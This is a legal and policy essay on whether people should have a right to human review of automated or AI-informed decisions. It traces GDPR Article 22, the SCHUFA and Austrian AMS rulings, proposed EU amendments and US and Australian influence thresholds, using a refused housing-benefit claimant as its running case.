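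The claim that a system can only generalise is harder to defend. Huq notes that designers can give a machine individual evidence, and a language model can now read a letter containing information that the form has no field for. A supporter of Binns could answer that the model still interprets the letter through patterns learned from other people, but so does an experienced officer. The difference, if there is one, is that the officer can decide that the usual pattern is irrelevant to this case and take responsibility for that decision.

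Officers also generalise badly, through prejudice and mental shortcuts. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that it does not follow that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Binns is more guarded, asking how individual justice can coexist with consistency and warning that human judgement can create inequities if organisations apply it unevenly. For instance, the recruiter in the ICO's example gave individual attention only to the candidates the tool favoured.

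The argument supports a claim to one human judgement, which the tenant has already had if an officer weighed her case. It supports a second only if the first was inadequate, for instance because the officer never learned what was unusual about her case. If the officer only clicked to confirm a prefilled refusal, her claim is as strong as if no officer had been involved.

### Dignity and being heard

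Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgement on grounds that would hold even if machines made better decisions. They appeal to democratic equality, which they understand as "role-reversibility", meaning that those who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. By their test, courts will be ready for robot judges when there are robot defendants. A human juror who votes to convict could one day be a defendant, which gives the vote what they call a "there but for the grace of god" quality.

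Claimants often want something simpler as well, which is to put their side to the person deciding. Together the two ideas give this argument:

1. Only someone who could come to stand in a person's place should judge her.
2. An AI system cannot stand in her place.
3. She should have a chance to put her case to whoever judges her.
4. Therefore, if a system decided her case, she should be able to have a human hear her and decide again.

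Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges must be open to role reversal, but sees this as a means to other ends. AI judges might not need role reversal if they could achieve those ends another way. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, defend the role-reversal requirement by linking it to mercy. They argue that someone who could be in the defendant's position is more able to show mercy, and that no machine could do so even in principle.

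Huq had already argued that mercy is a poor foundation for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. But a person could be entitled to a judge who is capable of mercy without being entitled to receive it. Still, the argument from mercy suits sentencing better than housing benefit, where the rules determine most of the relevant considerations.

Few people would claim that an AI system could need rent assistance, but human officials may not meet the standard of role reversal either. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury, which is made up of ordinary citizens who return to ordinary life. A salaried official may never expect to claim the benefit he administers. He could still lose his job and need it, so role reversal remains possible, but that possibility may influence him much less than it would a juror.

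Huq disputes the claim about being heard, arguing that people can find it humiliating to deal with an official, because a powerful stranger who may simply dislike them examines their failings. Users of Woebot, an automated therapy program, reportedly found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and Huq suggests that people on benefits, who often face stigma, might feel the same. This is a good reason not to force anyone to appear before an official, but it is a weak objection to a right that claimants are free not to use.

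He also suspects that the wish for human involvement is little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article, suggests that people may one day call for AI to make government decisions. If that happens, fewer people will ask for human review and the right will cost less to provide.

When an officer made the first decision, it may satisfy only one half of this argument. The officer could one day be a claimant himself, so he already meets the demand for role reversal. But he may have refused the tenant without hearing from her, much as DWP officials decided on a request from Roberts's landlord before Roberts could respond. Her complaint would be just as strong if no software had been involved. The council could address it without a second officer by having the first one hear her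 before he decides.

### Someone who must answer for the outcome

The case for accountability begins with the tenant's need for someone to explain the refusal and put it right:

1. When a decision harms someone, somebody must answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
3. A named human reviewer can.
4. Therefore, people should be able to have a named human review decisions about them.

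A council might object that it is already legally responsible for its decisions, whatever software it uses, but that responsibility does not explain why the tenant was refused. Huq argues that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they chose the data and set the system's aims. In the tenant's case, somebody had a reason for setting the cut-off at 80. That reason might justify the rule, but it does not address a tenant's complaint that her papers are in order and the council has misread them.

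The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a more serious difficulty in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that a human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, even if the operator had little control over what the system did. Her main examples are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. Similarly, a reviewer whose name appears on the decision could take the blame for it, which would protect the council and its supplier instead of the claimant.

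A plan in Nevada shows how this could happen. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes an AI tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify an unemployment claim. The stated hope was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agreed with the recommendation would sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. The referee's name would be on the ruling either way. Such investigations could help the agency find faults in the tool, but disagreeing would bring the referee more work and official attention than agreeing.

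Elish's point applies to reviewers who have responsibility without control, so the natural reply is to give them time, access to the evidence and freedom to disagree without penalty, while the agency remains responsible for the tool itself. A law that requires a human reviewer does not by itself guarantee any of this. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review after an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

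The need for accountability is at least as great when an officer made the first decision. An automatic decision leaves the council with no officer to blame, but an officer who weighed a score can say that he relied on it, while the supplier can say that the officer decided. His signature can make responsibility look settled when it is not. A colleague who reviews the file afresh will not settle it unless he can also find out how the tool produced the score and how much weight the officer gave it. The tenant needs an answer from someone with authority over both the tool and the decision.

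### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq considers several wider benefits of keeping humans involved. Human involvement might slow the state's use of force, as with armed drones, or leave room for the law to develop. It might also guard against automation bias, although in 2020 he found no strong evidence of that bias with machine learning and thought frequent audits would probably remedy it. He doubts that an individual right is the best way to secure any of these benefits. He also does not expect scattered, vulnerable people to use such a right to restrain governments or large companies, because privacy rights have achieved little against internet platforms.

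He also rejects the common complaint that machines are uniquely opaque. He argues that nobody can look directly into an official's mind either, and that experts can test a system by changing one input at a time and watching the output.

Huq bases his limits on automation on what machines can do. He argues that governments should not use machines where historical data is lacking, where nothing measurable captures the quality they care about (as critics say of tools that grade teachers), or where the decision involves moral judgement. For all other decisions, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

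Huq calls a tool well calibrated if it does not rely on flawed training data, meets the common standards of its industry, and respects due process (the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure), privacy and equality. This is broader than the usual statistical meaning, in which a score is calibrated if, among people given an 82% chance of something, it happens to about 82%. Huq offers the idea tentatively and leaves most of the detail to a companion article.

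The proposal has an advantage over review on request, because a better tool also helps people who would never complain. Huq uses Flint, Michigan, to show what can happen when people insist on human judgement for its own sake. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Relying on human judgement instead, the city found defective pipes far less often.

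But Huq's right would do little for Catherine Taylor, because he asks mainly whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it got her case wrong. Even a good system makes some mistakes, and someone who could prove a mistake in her own case would have no remedy under this right alone. Huq compares this with criminal trials, where the standard of reasonable doubt tolerates some wrongful convictions. But courts also let convicted people appeal, so the comparison counts against his view. And a tool that meets its industry's common standards may still be poor if those standards are low.

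A right to a good machine covers only part of the process when an officer makes the decision. Even if the housing-benefit score is perfectly calibrated, the officer may mistake a prediction of changed circumstances for evidence of fraud.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity, but proposes a different remedy. He wants the law to foster human agency by involving people before, after and "above" the loop and giving them other ways to contest automated decisions. This would still allow human review in some cases, without a general right to it.

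### A new human right, or a right to contest

Governments adopted forms of this right long before scholars agreed on its purpose. Huq traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts and officials from basing decisions about a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea, but Huq found little evidence of why its drafters included it and little sign that it had much effect.

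Shany (2023) uses the right to a human decision to examine how lawmakers should justify new human rights. He sets out three criteria, based mainly on how earlier rights gained recognition: moral claims, analysis of the problem the right would solve, and broad political support. The arguments from dignity and individual justice supply the moral claims. The analysis of the problem is weaker, because Huq's objections about total error remain partly unanswered. Political support is divided. The GDPR includes a form of the right, but the Council of Europe's AI treaty does not, and neither gives a right to human review of decisions people make with AI help.

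*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to the rules for whole systems on which American proposals for regulating AI had concentrated. Those rules often apply before anyone uses a system. The paper models the right on due process, which at its core means notice and some kind of hearing. A right to contest lets the tenant make her case, while a right to human review determines who must look at it. Under a right to human review alone, a council could re-examine her file and uphold the refusal without asking her what was wrong with it.

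A person's chances of getting an algorithmic decision reversed would depend on the evidence she could bring. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* identifies three kinds of evidence that should lead decision-makers to reverse a decision by their own standards: that the system used false information about her, that it ignored facts that would change the result, or that other models with equally good support disagree about her case.

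All three can still matter when an officer made the final decision. If the council's data overstated her wages, the refusal is wrong whether the software or the officer relied on the figure. If another, equally accurate model gives her a score of 61, she can argue that the officer gave the 82 too much weight.

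## Decisions that an automated system takes

European law has long protected people from decisions "based solely on automated processing", a much narrower protection than a general right to human review. That phrase is now in Article 22 of the GDPR, which normally stops applying once an official takes a real part in the decision. In 2023 a binding ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule this way.

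### Where "solely" came from

Huq traces the right to a French law of 1978, which contained two rules. Legislators applied the stricter one only to courts, which could not base a ruling about a person's behaviour on an automated personality profile. Public authorities and private organisations could use such a profile, as long as it was not the sole basis of their decision.

The EU adopted the looser version. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or significant effects that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of them, such as their creditworthiness or conduct. In explaining a 1992 draft, the European Commission warned that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. That danger exists only where a human takes part.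 The Commission also said the draft prohibited a person from strictly applying the machine's result, so it apparently thought that "solely" would cover such decisions.

The directive took effect through national laws, which differed. The GDPR replaced it in May 2018 and applies directly in every EU country. Its Article 22 kept the word "solely", added a person's explicit consent as a ground for automating a decision, and for the first time named a right to obtain human intervention.

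### Article 22, element by element

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU judgment usually known as SCHUFA, divides Article 22(1) into three conditions, all of which must be met for the article to apply. The case has to involve a decision about a person, automated processing has to be the only basis for that decision, and its effects on her have to be legal or similarly significant.

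The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, part of the law's explanatory preamble, extends the word to include "a measure" and gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

Token human involvement does not stop a decision from being based "solely" on automated processing, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators endorsed in 2018. The processing can include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The tenant's risk score is profiling. The DWP program that approved landlords' requests by fixed rules may not have been, since it did not assess what the tenants were like. The word "including" suggests that Article 22 covers both, but recital 71 refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects", so an organisation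 with a simple rule-based program could argue that the article does not cover its decisions.

A refusal of housing benefit easily meets the third condition, because it denies something the law grants. The regulators' guidelines give it as an example of a legal effect. The words "similarly significantly" extend the condition to decisions about people such as borrowers and job applicants, who have no legal right to the loan or the job.

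Where all three conditions hold, an organisation may automate the decision on one of three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A council deciding a benefit claim would usually need a law, because it has no contract with the claimant, and someone who needs help with the rent can hardly give or withhold consent freely. Article 22(4) sets stricter rules for sensitive data, such as the health details a disabled tenant might have to disclose. A council could automate a decision based on such data only with the tenant's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it would need suitable safeguards either way.

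When contract or consent is the ground for an automated decision, Article 22(3) guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to express a point of view, and a chance to contest the decision. Under the article's wording, a law that authorises automation need only contain "suitable measures". In 2023, however, the Court of Justice of the EU relied on recital 71 to hold that such a law must guarantee at least the same three things. A tenant refused automatically under such a law could therefore ask for a human to intervene too. The article does not specify who that human should be, or whether the refusal stands in the meantime.

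### How one signature changes the result

If a council's software refuses a tenant's claim without human involvement, Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and the refusal is unlawful unless a statute allows it. If an officer reads the same output, spends ten minutes on the tenant's file and signs the same refusal, Article 22 does not apply. The council then needs no special legal ground for the decision, and the tenant loses both the right to human intervention and the GDPR's specific right to information about the logic of automated decisions.

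An officer who signs a decision without reading it does not give the tenant the protection of human review, and in law his signature should not change whether the decision counts as automated. But the tenant would have to show how the officer spent his time, and the council keeps those records.

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) points out that many discrimination risks are much the same whether a decision is fully or partly automated. For example, a bank employee might decide on a loan after seeing an algorithm's assessment of the customer. The employee may simply follow the assessment, and any bias against women in it would then carry over into the decision.

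A rule limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing can be defended because it gives organisations a reason to employ people who can think about each case. Without the word "solely", the rule might cover even decisions that an official made with a calculator. Some laws are broader and also cover systems that substantially influence decisions. But under the European wording, a company that produced scores could say that its clients' employees made the decisions.

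Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that argument in 2014, under the old directive, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA. It held that scoring was an automated decision only if the client acted on the score alone, without examining the case further, and that the score was just preparation if a human still had to make the final decision.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

SCHUFA is a private company that rates consumers' creditworthiness for banks and other clients. It estimates the probability that a consumer will repay by comparing them with people who share their characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors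 and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that she might be unable to get an explanation from anyone. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic of an automated decision. The lender might have that duty, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be the decision.

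On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision where a third party such as a bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court found that the word "decision" can cover the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA, the German credit agency, produced its scores automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, so the score affected people at least significantly.

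The Court treated the scoring itself as the decision, without changing the meaning of "solely". No human was involved in the scoring, so nothing a bank employee did later could make it less automated. The Court reasoned that firms could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by dividing one refusal between two companies.

The judges also settled an older dispute about Article 22 by describing it as a "prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody invokes it. The minority view that a company may make automated decisions covered by the article until someone objects is no longer tenable in EU law.

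The Court treated the score as a decision because of what banks did with it, which is an awkward step in its reasoning. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score can be a decision, and notes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. On the Court's reasoning, the same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only information when it goes to a bank that reads the whole file. A scoring company might not know which kind of client it has. Not treating the score as a decision would still have been worse, because OQ would have had a right to an explanation that nobody was both able and obliged to give her.

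### What the ruling leaves open

The judgment does not define "strongly". In one paragraph the Court refers to a score that plays "a determining role", and its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023), uses that phrase to sum up the ruling. A factor can strongly influence a decision without determining it, as might be the case when a lender refuses 70% of people with low scores. The Court did not have to choose between the two descriptions, because refusals in "almost all cases" satisfy both.

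The Court did not ban credit scoring. It left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a provision of German data protection law authorised the scoring and contained adequate safeguards. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because the provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

The right to human intervention is harder to use when the credit score itself counts as the automated decision. Under Article 22(3), the request for intervention goes to the organisation responsible for that decision, which would be SCHUFA. An employee there could correct a false entry and recalculate the score, but could not grant OQ a loan. She would have to return to the lender with a better score and apply again.

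The argument about circumvention relied on there being three parties: the consumer, the agency and the bank. An organisation that creates and uses its own score cannot claim to lack information about it, so a court might see less need to treat an in-house score as a separate decision. But the wording of Article 22 does not depend on how many organisations take part, and an in-house score can be just as decisive for the person.

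### The ruling and the refused tenant

The tenant lives in England, and the UK has replaced Article 22 with its own rules. If her council were in an EU country, the four versions of her case would be decided roughly as follows.

| Version | Would Article 22 apply after SCHUFA? |
|---|---|
| Automatic: software refuses every claim above 80 | Yes, and it would have applied before the ruling |
| One-click: an officer confirms a prefilled refusal | Very probably, either because his part was a token one or because the score settled the result |
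| Weighed: an officer considers the score with other evidence | Only if he and his colleagues drew strongly on such scores |
| Queue: the score puts the claim at the top of the pile | Probably not, because it leads to a check and not to a refusal |

The ruling matters most in the weighed version, where its application depends on how officers use scores in practice. If officers refuse 97 of every 100 claims that score above 80, the pattern resembles the one in SCHUFA, and the tenant can argue that the software made the decision before the officer opened her file. If they refuse only 40, they evidently still have plenty of discretion. The DWP's pilot was closer to the second pattern, because many of its high-risk cases led to no change in entitlement.

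A high refusal rate is evidence, but not proof, that officers are simply following the software. Officers who refuse 97 claims in 100 may have checked every one and found that the software was right. A better test would compare claims with similar supporting documents but different scores. If officers refuse the ones with high scores and pay the others, the score is determining their decisions. The council could run that comparison, but a claimant could not, because she sees only her own file.

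Who made the score would also matter. The council in the hypothetical case runs its own software. Real councils receive scores from the DWP, much as banks receive them from SCHUFA, and an officer may not know why a claim scored high. That arrangement fits the Court's reasoning about circumvention better than the hypothetical case does, although the DWP's scores only select claims for checking.

If the tenant won this argument, the council would have to point to a law that authorised the scoring and gave her at least the chance to obtain human intervention and express her point of view. She would not automatically get her benefit. The council could reply that the officer had already intervened, but the Court listed the chance to express her point of view separately from human intervention, and an officer who never heard from her has not given her that chance.

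### The Austrian jobseekers

Austria's highest administrative court applied SCHUFA to a public body within two weeks of the judgment. The Austrian employment service (AMS) had developed a system to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as their age, gender, education and employment history. The system sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances, and the service planned to direct its most expensive support, such as training, mainly to the middle group. Counsellors could move a person to a different group.

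In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system from January 2021. One of its concerns was that counsellors would simply adopt the system's results. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It found that the decisions were not solely automated, because counsellors made the final decision.

On 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment. Following SCHUFA, it held that the calculation of a jobseeker's chances could itself be an automated decision if it decisively guided the counsellor's choice of group. A counsellor's formal power to disagree was therefore not enough to keep the system outside Article 22. The court returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the AMS system guided counsellors' choices in this way.

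The AMS case is closer than SCHUFA to the version of the tenant's claim in which the score is weighed. A public body used a score from its own system, and its employees met the people concerned and were free to depart from the result. If Article 22 can apply there, the SCHUFA ruling extends beyond credit agencies and cases with three parties. Courts in other countries need not follow the Austrian court, but its reading is consistent with the wording of the article.

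The Court of Justice ruled on automated credit checks again in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The judgment mainly concerns the explanation a person can demand.

### When software removes people before anyone looks

In both cases, a human decision-maker received a score. Often a person's case never reaches a human. Suppose 500 people apply for a job. A tool discards 400 applications that lack certain keywords, ranks the other 100 and passes the top 20 to a recruiter, who reads them carefully and interviews eight. Someone who inspected only the final choice would see the recruiter's careful work and miss the 480 people the tool had already rejected.

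Binns and Veale analysed such arrangements two years before SCHUFA. They warned that automation at an early stage can rule out outcomes at a later one, however good the human input there. The recruiter in the example may have complete authority over the 20 applications in front of her, but she can't hire someone whose application never reaches her. They also argued that focusing on the last step can distract regulators from the earlier ones, where much of the selection takes place.

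*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that had far more applicants than places in the 1980s. The school built a program to help sort them, using its staff's earlier admissions decisions as the model. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. Interviewers who later treated every candidate fairly could not have helped those whom such a program had already screened out.

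Binns and Veale also point out that it can be hard to tell which step is the decision. In the hiring example it could be the discarding, the ranking or the recruiter's choice, and each answer protects different people. SCHUFA makes it easier to argue that the discarding is the decision. The tool's output leads to rejection for all 400 discarded applicants, which is more than the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. The same goes for those ranked between 21 and 100. The applicant ranked twentieth is a much harder case. The recruiter read her application last and perhaps least generously, so the ranking influenced her chances, but nobody could easily say how strongly.

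An automated stage may significantly affect some people and not others. A council might, for example, use a filter that clears 95 benefit claims in 100 for payment and sends the other five to an investigator. If a stage is significant whenever it could harm someone, all 100 claimants have been through a significant automated step, and the council needs a legal ground for the whole filter. If only actual harm counts, the same software falls under Article 22 for some claimants and not for others, and the council learns which only after running it. The first reading puts heavy duties on a tool that mostly speeds up payments, and the second makes it difficult to plan safeguards in advance.

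A related problem is selective automation, as in the ICO's recruitment example. An organisation can truthfully describe its process as led by humans while automatically rejecting a minority of people. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could find an interpretation of Article 22 that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases like these.

Their doubts still largely apply after SCHUFA. The ruling works best where an automated step leads to one outcome nearly every time, and it helps little with systems that only nudge people toward an outcome. Some early steps may not even look like decisions about a person. If a council's website tells the tenant, after six questions, that she probably does not qualify for housing benefit, she may give up without claiming, which leaves no refusal letter for her to challenge and no file for an officer to review.

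### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law, which would rewrite Article 22. The current article begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and then lists exceptions. The Commission's version would instead set out the conditions under which organisations may take such decisions. In a position paper, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

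Replacing "forbidden except in three cases" with "allowed only in three cases" could change how courts apply the rule, even though the two are logically equivalent. Courts interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and the Court of Justice based part of its SCHUFA judgment on the prohibition. If the text no longer mentioned a right, companies would have a new argument for interpreting the conditions broadly.

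The more concrete change is to the contract exception. A company that relies on this exception must currently show that automation is necessary. The regulators' guidelines require it to consider less intrusive methods, so a lender whose staff could easily decide an application would struggle to show this. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. A company with several equally effective automated methods should still choose the least intrusive one, but it would not have to compare them with a human decision.

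Banks and employers would gain most from this change. It would not help a council, because a council has no contract with a housing-benefit claimant. A refused borrower could still ask for human intervention, so human judgement would come after the decision instead of before it, and only for people who ask.

The member states' governments, meeting in the Council of the EU (a different body from the Council of Europe), resisted part of the plan. By March 2026 their first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed this. The change to the contract exception remained in later texts. A compromise text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), explains Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but keeps the statement that the fact that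 a human could make a decision does not prevent a company from automating it. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does the same.

None of the drafts would change the word "solely". They differ on when a company may leave a decision to a machine, and none would better protect a person whose case an official decides with a machine's help.

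The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Press coverage focused on parts of it other than Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* covers much the same topics. The June draft therefore indicates the governments' thinking on Article 22 but may differ from their final position.

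The European Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the governments. It had not done so by 24 November, according to a law firm's summary, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that ranks them on privacy. Until the Parliament and the governments agree on a text and it takes effect, Article 22 applies in its 2018 form, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA.

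## Decisions that an AI system substantially informs

A law that covers more than solely automated decisions must set a minimum degree of AI influence. If the minimum is too low, a council owes a refused tenant a human review merely because software sorted the officer's emails. If it is too high, the council can avoid the duty to review by having an officer spend a few minutes on each file.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty uses the phrase "substantially informed" to set the minimum that AI must contribute to a decision for the treaty's provisions on contesting decisions to apply. Paragraph 102 of the treaty's Explanatory Report calls this a threshold that not every use of AI in decision-making meets, and leaves each state to define it consistently with human rights law.

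The treaty's wording limits that freedom a little. Article 14 covers decisions that a system "made or substantially informed". If a state counted only decisions with no real human involvement, the words "substantially informed" would add nothing. A state could also hardly count every decision written up with a spell-checker. But one state could protect the tenant whose officer weighed her score of 82 against her payslips, another could exclude her, and both could claim to follow the treaty.

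### Seven wordings, from wide to narrow

Legislators and regulators elsewhere have used at least seven other phrases. The table starts with the one that requires the AI system to have the least influence on the decision. The last column applies each phrase to the tenant's weighed refusal, although some of these laws protect only workers and none was written for English councils.

| Wording | Law | Definition | Would the words fit the weighed refusal? |
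|---|---|---|---|
| "taken or supported" | EU Platform Work Directive | None for "supported" | Yes |
| "substantial factor" | Colorado, 2024 | Assists in making the decision and is capable of altering its outcome | Yes |
| "on the basis of the output" | EU AI Act, Article 86 | None | Yes, if the score was one of the grounds |
| "materially influence" | Colorado, 2026 | A more than trivial factor that affects the outcome | Probably |
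| "substantially and directly related" | Australian Privacy Act | None | Probably, if the score is closely tied to the decision |
| "primarily relies" | California SB 947 | None | Only if the score was the main reason |
| "replace or substantially replace" | California privacy regulations | The organisation uses the output without human involvement | No |

The order of the middle rows is debatable because courts have not yet interpreted most of these phrases. The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, has the widest wording, since a score can "support" a refusal that the officer would have made anyway.

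Colorado's 2024 law defined "substantial factor" more broadly than the phrase suggests. An AI system's output qualified if it assisted the decision and was capable of altering it, even if it did not play a large part. The state replaced the law before it took effect.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the 2026 replacement for the state's earlier AI law, covers an output only if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and affects the outcome. The second condition is unclear because the bill's examples of affecting an outcome include "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". A change in the decision-maker's procedure might therefore be enough, even if the decision would have been the same without the output. The technology trade group CCIA, in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools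 do not trigger the law where a human retains full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output.

Article 86 of the AI Act contains no word such as "solely" or "substantially", but it applies only to high-risk systems, and a system's influence on decisions helps determine whether it is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. The tenant's risk score is profiling, so a council in the EU could not rely on the exception to avoid Article 86.

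California's SB 947, which covers discipline and dismissal at work, does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review (2026) expects litigation to test the term's meaning. Suppose a productivity score accounts for 40% of a manager's reasons for dismissing someone, a supervisor's report for 30% and a customer complaint for 30%. The score is the largest single reason, but the other two together outweigh it, so a court could reasonably find either that the manager primarily relied on the score or that they did not.

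Under the state's privacy regulations, a system "substantially replaces" human decision-making only when a business uses its output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). This wording also sounds like a matter of degree, but the rules don't cover the tenant's case if an officer properly considers her file, however much the score influences him.

The phrases also trigger different duties. From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must describe the relevant programs in their privacy policies. Under SB 947, an employer that primarily relies on a tool must have a human corroborate the result. A wide threshold is easier to justify when an organisation only has to add a paragraph to a policy than when a trained person has to spend an hour on each request.

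### Three tests of influence

The wordings draw on three different ways to measure influence.

The outcome test is whether the decision would have been different without the output. If the officer would have paid the tenant's claim without seeing the score of 82, the score made the difference. This is close to what a refused claimant wants to know. But the test requires a judgement about something that never happened, and it fails when either of two reasons would have been enough. If the officer would have refused the claim on the score alone or on a suspicious payslip alone, removing either one changes nothing, so the test implies that neither influenced him. American courts met the same problem in negligence cases where two fires merged and either would have burned down the house. They asked instead whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

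The weight test measures how much the human relied on the output. A regulator can move this threshold considerably without changing the statute, as Colorado's experience shows. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two meanings of a "de minimis" factor. Under Standard 1, a factor was de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it could be de minimis if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

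Suppose the officer refuses the tenant mainly because her bank statements show undeclared savings, and partly because of her score. Standard 1 covers her, since a partial reason is not trivial, but Standard 2 probably does not. In October the department chose Standard 2, which the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Standard 2 is a strained reading of "de minimis", because a consideration that supplied a quarter of someone's reasons would not ordinarily count as trivial.

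Weight is also hard to measure, even where an organisation uses a formula. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that the August draft gave an example of a letter telling a rejected job candidate that an automated score was "equally weighed" with her interviewers' scores. If interviewers gave one candidate 72 and another 70, and the tool gave them 60 and 90, the averages would be 66 and 80, and the interviewers' preferred candidate would lose by 14 points. The letter would describe the formula accurately, but the tool would have determined the result because its scores differed by 30 points and the interviewers' by only 2.

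The step test is whether the organisation's procedure requires the output before anyone can decide. This is much easier to check, because the council's manual and software will show it, and the answer is the same for every claimant. However, a required output may have no effect on a particular case. The test also excludes optional outputs, even when one determines the result. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) points out that recruiters and managers may use public AI tools on their own initiative. An officer might similarly paste the tenant's letter into a chatbot and follow its advice.

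### A thousand claims

Suppose a council receives 1,000 claims. Its officers would refuse 100 without seeing the risk scores. After seeing the scores, they refuse 150, including 90 of those 100.

| | Would refuse without the score | Would pay without the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse with the score | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Pay with the score | 10 | 840 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

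The score changed 70 decisions, adding 60 refusals and preventing 10. The council can truthfully report that the score changed only 7% of its decisions, and a welfare adviser can also truthfully say that 40% of refusals depended on the score, because 60 of the 150 people refused would otherwise have been paid.

The adviser's figure is more relevant to a right to review adverse decisions, since the 840 people who were paid either way have nothing to contest. If a council used the lower figure to show that the score had little influence, it would mostly be reporting how many claims were straightforward. Neither figure measures whether the score improved the decisions. The score's influence is a reason to let someone check the result, but all 60 extra refusals could still be correct if the score prompted officers to look harder at claims that were wrong.

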